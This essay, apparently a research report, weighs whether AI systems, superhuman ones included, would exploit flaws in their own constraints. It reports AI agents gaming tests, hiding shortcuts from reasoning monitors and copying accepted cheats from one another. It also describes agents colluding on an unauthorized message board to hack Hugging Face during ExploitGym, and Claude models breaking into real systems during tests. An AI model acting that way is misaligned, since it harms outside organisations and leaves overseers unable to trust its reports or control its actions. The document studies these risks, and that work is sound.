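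Google's researchers also describe a flaw that an autonomous AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week. Exploiting it required no password and the software gives access to other machines, so the flaw would have been attractive to attackers whoever had found it. The researchers treat such cases as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

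### Why exploitation has lagged behind discovery

Garrity's explanation is that defenders have benefited more than attackers so far. A software maker that finds a flaw in its own code can prepare a fix before anyone else knows about it. The flaw then enters the register with its patch, which adds to the number of CVEs but gives attackers little to use against people who update. Garrity adds that this could change as the most capable models become more widely available.

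There are signs that this is changing. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used a zero-day exploit developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google may have prevented that by finding it first. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google's security chief, deSouza (2026), predicts that code will become harder to exploit than ever once developers build these models into their work, but that there will be "a critical window of risk" before then.

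A head start also helps only if organizations install the patches. Verizon found that the median time to fully fix a flaw in CISA's catalog was 43 days, while Rapid7 found that the average time to attack for high-severity flaws was three days. The samples differ, but the gap is wide enough that many organizations must be exposed for weeks.

Another possibility is that the attacks have happened but nobody has noticed them yet. Garrity's 31-day count treats every group of flaws alike, so it accounts for delays in attacking flaws but not for delays in detecting the attacks. Google warns that its count of zero-days for 2025 may change as past incidents are discovered, and the same must be true of 2026. The count of about 200 would have to rise to about 285 for early attacks to have kept pace with publication. Late evidence could well add those 85 or so, given that Kenna's two counts for 2019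 differed by a factor of seven.

Officials expected exploitation to rise, but for months it did not. At the start of November, the NCSC's head warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not observed an increase in exploitation to match the increase in discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They ran hacking frameworks, which security testers had developed for their own work, on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to better ones.

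That detail supports the explanation that attackers already had enough flaws. Ablon and Bogart wrote in 2017 that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, and that a few spares might be all anyone needed. Such an attacker is limited by labor rather than by the supply of flaws. Cheap labor lets them use the same flaws on more victims, which raises the number of attacks but barely changes the number of exploited flaws. Similarly, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but probably won't fundamentally change their goals. If this is right, the exploitation rate is a poor measure of AI's effect on security, because most of the effect would show up elsewhere, such as in the number of attacks.

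AI's share of attacks is still uncertain. Rapid7 found AI use in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, though investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. By mid-November, Google had published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a post whose title makes a far stronger claim and which also promotes the company's defensive products.

Many of the newly found flaws are trivial, but some are probably useful to attackers. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, in step with the total or slightly faster. These were only 3 percent of published flaws, but 350 a month is many times more than attackers exploited by Google's count. A shortage of useful flaws therefore can't be what is holding attackers back.

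Much of the new exploit code is useless. VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) found that AI was driving the increase, that fake AI-written exploits were common for well-known flaws, and that entries were usually rejected because they contained no exploit code. A count of published exploits would therefore exaggerate how much easier attacks have become.

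Defenders' head start, late evidence and attackers' existing supply of flaws could all help explain the low exploitation rate, but they lead to different expectations for 2027. If the evidence is merely late, the counts for early 2026 will keep rising. If defenders had better tools, exploitation of new flaws should increase as open models improve. If attackers already had enough flaws, breaches could multiply while the exploitation rate stays low or falls further. The NCSC's November report best fits the last explanation, but it covers less than three months in one country.

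### One network under directed attack

A test published on December 1, 2026 gave a very different impression of what AI can do with flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Only that April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

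The new network, called Zero Energy, had stronger security controls. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a weak path for the models to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

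| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute said the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its test networks before. Its chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

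Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favored the attacker: the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team matters most for comparison with real attacks. In the earlier formula for an attacker who risks capture, it makes the chance of catching a failed attempt zero, so an attacker with any chance of success would eventually get in. But GPT-5.6 Sol never did, which suggests that the easy conditions were not enough by themselves. The time and cost are also informative, since the successful break-in took less than a day.

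Twelve successes in 12 runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12. More importantly, all 12 runs were on the same network, Zero Energy, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into that network, but not what share of real networks it could break into.

At this price, attacks could be profitable even with a much lower success rate. Suppose that attacks succeeded against only one real network in 50, and that each attempt cost $168 whether it worked or not. A success would then cost $8,400 on average, which is very little for a criminal who expects to extort $100,000. According to Herley, cost is the main limit on attackers' effort, and it may soon limit attacks on individual companies much less. Safeguards, defenders and the risk of arrest would still add to the cost.

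The test result is compatible with the low exploitation rate. That rate is measured across a large population of flaws, and attackers can choose which flaws to use and whom to attack. They ignore a flaw if another is easier to use, and they give up on a company if another is less well defended. In the test, the model had one target and kept working on it. It needed only one way in, so it could succeed every time and still leave most of the network's weaknesses unused.

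The flaws may differ too. The register consists mainly of mistakes in published software, but Ablon and Bogart note that vulnerabilities can also include misconfigurations and missing controls. A company can have a badly chosen setting, unique to it, that will never get a CVE number. Someone targeting that company has a reason to look for the setting, unlike someone attacking thousands of companies. A determined attacker may therefore have more ways into a network than its list of known flaws suggests, and using them would not raise the exploitation rate.

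The situation of an AI working against its own constraints would resemble the test more than the register, because the AI would have one target and could keep trying. But the institute had told the models to attack, so their success isn't evidence that an AI would choose to do so.

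## Would a superhuman AI attack its own constraints?

Most flaws in an AI's constraints would do no harm unless something exploited them. An attacker needs the ability to exploit a flaw, a motive, and enough information to find it. Human criminals often lack at least one of these, which helps keep the exploitation rate for software vulnerabilities low. The main objection to applying that rate to AI is that a superhuman AI would have plenty of all three. This objection is fairly strong on ability but weaker on motive, because an AI has a reason to break its limits only if its goals conflict with them, and the two sides disagree about how likely that is.

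### Ability, motive and information

The nonprofit research group FAR.AI made a similar division in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for making an AI safe rely on a second AI, called a helper, to train the main one or check its work. For example, developers may train a "reward model" to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the main AI to give answers the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has a blind spot, the main AI can earn high scores for bad answers. FAR.AI rated five kinds of plan by the main AI's ability and incentive to exploit its helper.

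| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the AI according to a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Use AI helpers to judge work that people can't easily check alone | Medium | High | High |
| Train the AI to imitate examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Extend an imitation-trained AI by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
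| Test or inspect the AI with auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, but they show why ability alone is a poor guide to risk. The plan with the highest ability rating gets only a medium risk rating, because an AI consulting copies of itself does better by avoiding questions that would cause the copies to make mistakes.

FAR.AI counts what an AI knows about the helper as part of its ability to fool it. The AI may have only a general idea of how the helper works, or it may be able to send the helper queries or read its code and internal settings. A helper that developers use only once, as a final check, is hard to fool because the AI may not know what the tests are and can't practice on them. But if an expensive AI fails the check, the company will probably adjust the AI and test it again, which gives it more chances to fool the helper.

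An attacker doesn't have to be more sophisticated than its target. FAR.AI's researchers trained an AI to beat KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. They used less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and their AI won 97 percent of its games against it. Without further training, it also won about 3 percent of games against two other strong Go programs, a low rate but higher than human professionals manage. An exploit developed on one system can therefore sometimes work on another that the attacker wasn't trained against.

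In FAR.AI's analysis, an AI can have an "incentive" without wanting anything. Training on a reward model changes the AI in whatever direction raises its score, so it can lead the AI to produce outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. For instance, reward models have given high scores to gibberish, and developers have to restrain the training to prevent the AI from producing it.

### The case that an AI would have all three

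The Arbital page on AI safety argues that designers tend to imagine an attacker who gives up. Its example is a machine that performs a dangerous action only if someone enters the right password. The builder has put the machine in a fortress and proved mathematically that it only answers yes or no. But the program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject.

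Suppose the password has 20 lowercase letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, far too many to try. But an attacker who times the rejections can find the first letter, then the second, and so on, with at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses. The attacker would have to repeat each guess many times to average out random delays, but that only takes time. The builder's proof was correct, but it didn't cover how long rejections take, and those timings leaked the password.

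A superhuman AI might notice many leaks of this kind that people had never considered. Arbital distinguishes between security against a little brother, against a major government, and against a superintelligence, and calls the last kind "unobtainable". It also warns that an AI that can communicate with people could probably manipulate them, no matter how well they had secured the computer.

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, has made a related argument about the difference between useful and secure systems. Unlike a badly built bridge, an AI with the wrong goals might search for its own weak points, hide what it found, and wait for a good moment to use it. Making that AI more capable would make it more useful but also better at finding weaknesses. Pace compares partial monitoring to watching prisoners in one part of a prison, which may only lead them to dig their tunnel somewhere else.

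The strongest version of this view is that a misaligned superhuman AI would find every loophole people can think of and more, so disaster is the default. *The Alignment Problem*, a LessWrong summary of Yudkowsky's views by a more optimistic writer, adds that developers might not get even one retry against such an attacker. The AI, by contrast, could fail repeatedly and still win.

Yudkowsky wants developers to avoid making the AI an adversary in the first place, rather than try to outwit a hostile one. On the Arbital page, the "first line of defense" is an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, and physical barriers are only a precaution. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky also tells developers never to run a search that would harm them if it found something, even if they expect it to find nothing. Most of his critics would also rather not have to outwit a hostile superhuman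 AI, and mainly disagree with him about how hard it is to avoid building one.

### Small mistakes and serious ones

Not everyone who worries about AI flaws thinks every bug is dangerous, but one commenter on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* wrote that "mundane programming mistakes" in a supposedly aligned AI "could easily kill us all." The software record is a reasonable reply to a claim that broad, because most mundane software mistakes never lead to an attack.

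Soares takes a milder view. In a passage that another LessWrong commenter quoted with approval, he said he expected any large program to contain plenty of trivial flaws, and that an AI's code could be worth running without being bug-free or proven safe. He thought even a serious design flaw would most likely leave the system either not working or so obviously misaligned that developers could see they shouldn't release it. He worries about a mistake early in the design that looks small but makes the finished system extremely hard to align.

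He compares this to a decision about the programming language C in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. A program that mishandles the marker can read or write past the end of the text, and this has been a major source of vulnerabilities ever since.

The exploitation rate is weak evidence about a mistake of this kind. The register lists the resulting vulnerabilities separately, and attackers may never use most of them, but a count of unused entries doesn't show that they share a cause. But Soares expects that even serious flaws will usually lead to something less than catastrophe, so his version doesn't imply that any flaw makes disaster nearly certain. A pessimist who accepts his version needs a further reason to think that developers would release a misaligned AI anyway.

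The commenter who quoted Soares suggested one. A careful team might keep failing its own safety tests, keep patching the AI without understanding the underlying problem, and eventually produce a version that passed for the wrong reason. Suppose each new version has a 5 percent chance of being aligned, and the test passes every aligned version but also 10 percent of misaligned ones. A team that tests one version and gives up if it fails has a 9.5 percent chance of releasing a misaligned AI. A team that keeps trying until a version passes has a chance of

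0.095 / (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 66 percent

The test is equally good in both cases, and none of these AIs is trying to fool it. The second team finds the weakness in the test through its own persistence.

### Does training involve an attacker?

The most detailed reply to the security comparison is *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), by the alignment researcher Quintin Pope. Pope argues that training an AI to have good values is unlike computer security because there is usually no intelligent opponent looking for holes in the method. Attackers adapt to a security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks, so it will soon block almost none, but a training method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time will keep doing so, because the training process doesn't change itself to defeat the method.

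Pope accepts that an AI faces opponents once a company releases it. Users look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a chatbot to break its rules, and *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares their search with the hunt for zero-days. But the attacker in those cases is the user. Pope wrote that "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself," though the remark was about the chatbots of early 2023, not later AI agents.

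He also argues that an AI's values don't have to withstand every possible input. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but people with good values try to stay out of such situations. An AI that wanted to keep its values could do the same and help protect its own constraints. In that case, greater ability would make an aligned AI safer but a misaligned one more dangerous.

The 99 percent figure is less reassuring the more often developers use the method. If they trained 100 AIs and the failures were independent, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one was misaligned. That AI could then become an intelligent opponent, even though the failure that produced it was an accident. Developers might therefore need a failure rate much lower than 1 percent, but they could work toward it without anyone trying to stop them.

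Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but argues that a possible future adversary can't interfere with alignment research today. In the comments on Pope's post, a reader said that the difference between ordinary software engineering and computer security is whether the system is "thinking back". Pope answered that the training process isn't thinking back. The reader accepted this but replied that developers largely decide whether the resulting AI will be an adversary when they choose the training data and what to reward, so they should ask how a plan could break while no adversary exists yet.

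Pope shows that an unreliable training method doesn't get worse because something is trying to defeat it, and the reader shows that developers can't wait for an attacker before thinking about security. They still disagreed about how many of the available training choices lead to misaligned AI, and neither gave a number.

A commenter on the Arbital page had already distinguished two concerns that the security comparison tends to conflate. One is that an AI may pursue its assigned goal too well, as AIXI would by seizing its reward signal. The other is that training for one goal may produce an AI that pursues another. The commenter thought it sensible to assume that an AI might pursue its goal very effectively, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive result of training might be a malicious superintelligence.

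The reply on the page was that humans are an example, because evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet they ended up wanting many other things. Pope rejects this comparison because evolution shaped the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, but each person acquires most of their likes and dislikes from experience. People who like ice cream learned to like it by eating it, so they aren't an example of a trained system changing its behavior in a new environment. If Pope is right, human history gives less reason to expect AI training to go wrong, though it still could.

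### Does the objection assume its conclusion?

If an AI attacks its constraints because it is misaligned, then the claim that a superhuman AI would attack its constraints assumes that it is misaligned. Using this claim to show that misalignment is likely would be circular.

The charge of circularity doesn't apply to every version of the objection, because an AI's goals and its constraints can each be flawed. A flaw in the goals can give an AI a motive to exploit a flaw in the constraints, so it isn't circular to say that an AI whose goals conflict with its constraints will probably look for a way around them. But a flaw in the constraints doesn't supply a motive by itself. An AI that can edit a program's tests, but only wants to repair the program, will leave the tests alone.

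Let q be the chance that an AI has a motive to break its limits. Let a be the chance that the flaw in its constraints is exploited if it has this motive, and b the chance if it doesn't, perhaps by accident or because of an outside attacker. The overall chance of exploitation is then

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a motivated superhuman AI would almost always succeed, as the objection claims, so a is 99 percent. Suppose also that b is 1 percent.

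| Chance of a motive (q) | Overall chance of exploitation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 94% |

The overall chance is almost the same as q. So even if the objection is completely right about ability and information, it doesn't make exploitation near-certain without a separate argument that q is close to 100 percent. Someone who prefers a 5 percent estimate can't take q from the software record either, because that record shows how often human attackers found a flaw worth using, not how often training produces an AI with a motive.

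Pessimists argue that q is high because acceptable goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. The two possible outcomes, aligned and misaligned, need not be equally likely. Optimists reply that developers are aiming at the acceptable goals instead of picking at random. They add that an AI in early training is too weak to do much damage, so its goals need to be right only by the time it could seize power. In a review in Lawfare, Kraus lists how difficult alignment is as a question that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, and lists separately whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity.

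### Would slightly wrong goals be enough?

An AI with imperfect goals might not want to escape its constraints. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) examines why many people expect that it would. They often picture a "utility maximizer", a system that always does whatever most increases a fixed measure of success. For many such measures, more resources allow more success, so the system has a reason to seek control over almost everything. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. They could settle for red cubes, but they would still conflict if there wasn't enough energy for both projects.

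No real system can be a perfect utility maximizer, because the calculations would be too large. Grace uses "pseudo-agents" for systems that push toward a goal without being maximizers. A thermostat is a very weak one. A much stronger one might keep a room at the right temperature by upgrading the house, paying for research and eventually running a mining empire. Between these extremes, an AI might make a retailer more profitable by planning and forecasting as a good manager would, without trying to manipulate everyone's brains. Such an AI could leave a hole in its constraints unused because it had not learned that kind of behavior.

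Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer such systems. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways, and they may feel the same about AI. Grace admits that the strength of these pressures is unknown. She also described a future in which most demand was for programs that transform an input without pursuing any outcome. AI companies have since built agents that pursue outcomes, such as the ones that broke into the UK institute's test network. This makes the future she described less likely, although those agents were pursuing a goal that people had given them.

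Even a utility maximizer might not be a disaster if its goals were close enough to human ones. People's values differ, but most people wouldn't consider a future shaped by someone else's values as bad as extinction. Grace suggests that an AI might learn human values about as accurately as image generators have learned human faces, which they almost never draw without a nose. She doesn't know how close the AI's values would need to be, and she makes a large exception for an AI that understands its situation and might only pretend to have the values its developers wanted. Its real goals could then be almost anything, and good behavior in training is weak evidence against such pretense.

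An AI's motive to attack its constraints may also depend less on how much its values differ from its developers' than on whether the constraints block something it wants. An AI that shares its developers' values but cares slightly too much about finishing tasks has a reason to disable a timer that would stop it halfway through. An AI whose values differ more, but only in its very strange taste in poetry, might have no reason to disable anything.

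### Why persistence may not be enough

Even a tireless attacker can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky accepts this in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, where his security expert says that if a system has no ways to misbehave, it doesn't matter whether the attacker is cleverer than the defender. For example, not even a superintelligence could beat a perfect tic-tac-toe player.

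Defenders have sometimes gained a lasting advantage in more serious contests. FAR.AI gives the example of cryptography. Attackers broke most codes for centuries, and in 1999 they broke the Data Encryption Standard, which was introduced in 1975. But its 2001 replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard, still appeared secure in practice when FAR.AI published its analysis in 2023.

AI systems had a much worse record. FAR.AI knew of no AI system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. It guessed that AI had a 20 percent chance of being made safe from catastrophic exploitation before the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society on a very large scale. It put the chance of this happening only afterward at 45 percent, and the chance of it never happening at 35 percent.

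In the Go experiments, looking further ahead fixed one of KataGo's weaknesses but not another. One attack won 99 percent of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, but lost once KataGo examined 32 positions before each move. A later attack still won 76 percent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than the roughly 2,000 it needs to be strongly superhuman.

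Whether persistence succeeds also depends on what the defender allows. The attack on the password machine works because each guess reveals a little information and nothing limits the number of guesses. If the machine locked after three mistakes, or always took the same time to answer, persistence would not help in this attack. An AI's developers could similarly restrict its attempts and what it learns from them. They could also try to catch it, and by the earlier calculations, detection can outweigh unlimited willingness to retry.

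But such restrictions can make the AI less useful. Arbital suggests that if security against a superintelligence is possible at all, it might look like a machine that checks mathematical proofs and can send out only 20 bits, enough to choose one of about a million possible messages. Even then, according to Arbital, it's doubtful that anyone could be sure the machine wasn't leaking information some other way, such as through radio waves from its hardware. Companies want AI that can hold conversations and write programs, which requires sending far more than 20 bits.

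### What should count as proof?

Nobody can safely show a superhuman AI escaping human control, so the two sides also disagree about what other evidence should count. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, lc illustrates the value of working attacks with an imaginary conversation in the 1980s. Someone warns the programmer of fingerd, a network program written in C, that the language makes it easy to overwrite memory by accident. The two have only a vague idea of how an attack would work, so they agree on a plausible defense that doesn't stop the real attack, and years later most of the internet goes down.

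In lc's second version, the programmer insists on a demonstration. The critic spends eight weeks on it, discovers the original idea was wrong, and returns with a working attack on a sample program. The program sets aside 64 bytes for a password but doesn't check the length, so a longer one overwrites nearby memory and lets the attacker take control. The demonstration suggests a better defense, stopping the computer from running instructions stored in that part of memory. lc admits attackers would eventually get around this too, but thinks people who have seen a real attack are better prepared for the next one.

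The general warning about C was right in both versions, though, before anyone had written an exploit. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, acts on such warnings. When a crash shows signs of memory corruption, its developers presume that someone could exploit at least some such bugs with enough effort, so they treat the bug as a security problem and keep the details private until they have a fix.

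Supporters of "POC || GTFO" answer that Mozilla has good evidence for its presumption. Security researchers have turned tens of thousands of similar bugs into serious attacks, whereas alignment researchers have no comparable record and often disagree about what the real problems are. That distinction is fair, but a mathematical argument can also justify taking a threat seriously before anyone demonstrates it. In 2006 cryptographers held a conference on codes that could resist quantum computers, when the best demonstration of the threat had factored 15 into 3 × 5, because mathematics showed what a larger machine could do. The argument that AIXI would seize its reward signal is almost as clear, but nobody can build AIXI, and the systems people do build are much harder to reason about.

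How much proof to ask for also depends on the claim. If someone says that a particular flaw will lead to disaster, it is reasonable to ask for a demonstration or a very good argument. Barnett and colleagues were asking for this kind of evidence when they complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had offered parables. Mozilla's practice of fixing bugs in case someone exploits them doesn't provide it, since that is sensible even when the chance of exploitation is only a few percent. But if a developer says that a complex system almost certainly has no serious flaws, software makers have been wrong about this often enough to justify doubt, even if nobody can name a flaw.

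Less dangerous demonstrations are possible. In the comments on his post, lc ranked three, from most to least convincing: misalignment in a real commercial product, a failure that researchers create with standard AI tools, and a failure that appears only under specially designed conditions. Another commenter objected that perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people, nearly all at AI companies, had the access needed to study the most capable models.

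Even a successful demonstration might not settle the argument. Pope notes that security researchers can usually tell whether they have broken something, but alignment researchers often disagree about what a result means. For example, some people see jailbreaks as proof that current methods have failed to align chatbots, while Pope thinks they show only that clever users can mislead a mostly well-behaved system.

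A commenter on lc's post agreed that most experiments in which an AI learned the wrong goal were genuine demonstrations, but called them weak. The CoinRun AI kept running to the end of the level, as it had in training. Pessimists fear an AI that would behave well during testing and differently once it had a chance to escape. A demonstration of that would be more convincing if nobody had told the AI to attack or deliberately given it a bad goal, because its motive would then have come from ordinary training.

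## How often are flaws in today's AI systems exploited?

In tests, AI agents have exploited flaws in their own tasks far more often than human attackers exploit known software flaws. The rates range from zero to almost 100 percent, and the same model can be near either end depending on its instructions and what it has seen other agents do. These tests are more direct evidence than software exploitation rates, because the attacker is an AI and the flaw is often in a rule or check meant to limit it. But researchers designed most of the tests to make cheating tempting, and the results don't measure the same thing as software exploitation rates.

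### When the only way to pass is to cheat

Researchers can measure reward hacking by giving an AI a task that it can't complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) does this with programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions. Suppose the task is to write a program that adds two numbers, but one of the tests expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails that test, but one with a special rule for 2 and 2 passes, and the rule shows that the AI cheated.

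OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of one set of these tasks, even though the designers had worded the instructions to discourage it. Models cheated less on the benchmark's other set. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using problems from the same benchmark. The instructions banned special rules for test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the 60 agents that worked alone, 4 cheated (7 percent), but with so few agents, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 16 percent.

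When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a comparable group without it. The sentence left the ban on cheating in place and only described how the grading worked, which an agent could often guess in a real job.

### How cheating spreads

Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

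The 94 percent applies to one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which made up about four-fifths of all the agents in the study. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

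Seeing that a teammate's cheat was accepted shows an agent a method that works and also suggests that cheating is allowed. To separate these two effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent when they read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate. Apparent permission therefore made agents more likely to copy the cheat, but most copied it even without that permission.

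In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and of the 172 agents that saw it next, 59 (34 percent) cheated anyway. The earlier formula for repeated attacks assumed that catching an attacker ends the attack, but here other agents could still learn from the cheats the reviewer had caught.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better, at least early on. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the system had marked a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

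Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the study is better evidence about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. The spread varied greatly between tasks. In 256-agent networks that each had one planted cheater, the share of agents that cheated on one problem grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

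Counts of cheating also depend on how researchers detect it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search that text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts it discussed in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

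That last figure is a share of the shortcuts taken, so it doesn't measure how often the model cheated when it had the chance. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of the first and 80 of the second in its reasoning. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report that cheating had fallen by 10 percent, when it had risen by 26 percent. The training itself lowered the visible share, which corresponds to P in Geer's formula, from 89 to 64 percent.

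The run was small and wasn't used for any product. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a similar run without the penalty on visible reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

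The test, called ExploitGym, measured hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified vulnerability and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. The test's designers had accidentally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified vulnerability couldn't be used to break in.

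Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On July 8 some of them discovered they could leave messages for one another in a system they all used to install software. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could have submitted the right answers without breaking into anything. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have.

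This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. One agent found working login details exposed on the internet, and on July 11 others used weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to get further in. About 700 agents took part. Many stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

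Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive was to learn about the scorer, rather than to steal answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research, and because they tended to help their peers. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only their assigned practice programs. They were trying to get a passing score, and the limits on them were an obstacle. The incident therefore falls between the UK institute's test, where the AI attacked the network it was told to attack, and the pessimists' fear of an AI that wants to escape.

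The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, fewer than 4 percent took part, which is similar to the exploitation rate for software. But most of the others may never have found the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. This second figure better indicates what agents do when they know about the opportunity, though by then most agents on the board were already trying to cheat.

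Of the 700 agents that started hacking Hugging Face, a few made the important discoveries and hundreds followed. Their decisions weren't independent, so statistically this was closer to one large event than to 700 small ones.

The agents also found a way for the group to keep learning after a member failed. Some volunteered to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, and "recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left who would do the same. These agents posted what they learned on the board, where others could use it.

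The investigation can explain how this attack happened, but not how often similar ones do. OpenAI restricted it to seven questions and to events before July 14, and the investigators couldn't run their own tests on the main model involved. Their remit also didn't include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May.

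### Incidents found late

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude may therefore have thought the systems were part of the exercise. If so, a flaw in its constraints led to real break-ins even though Claude had no motive to get around them.

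Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That is one incident per 47,000 transcripts. The scan missed another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident from January 2026 that wasn't found until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

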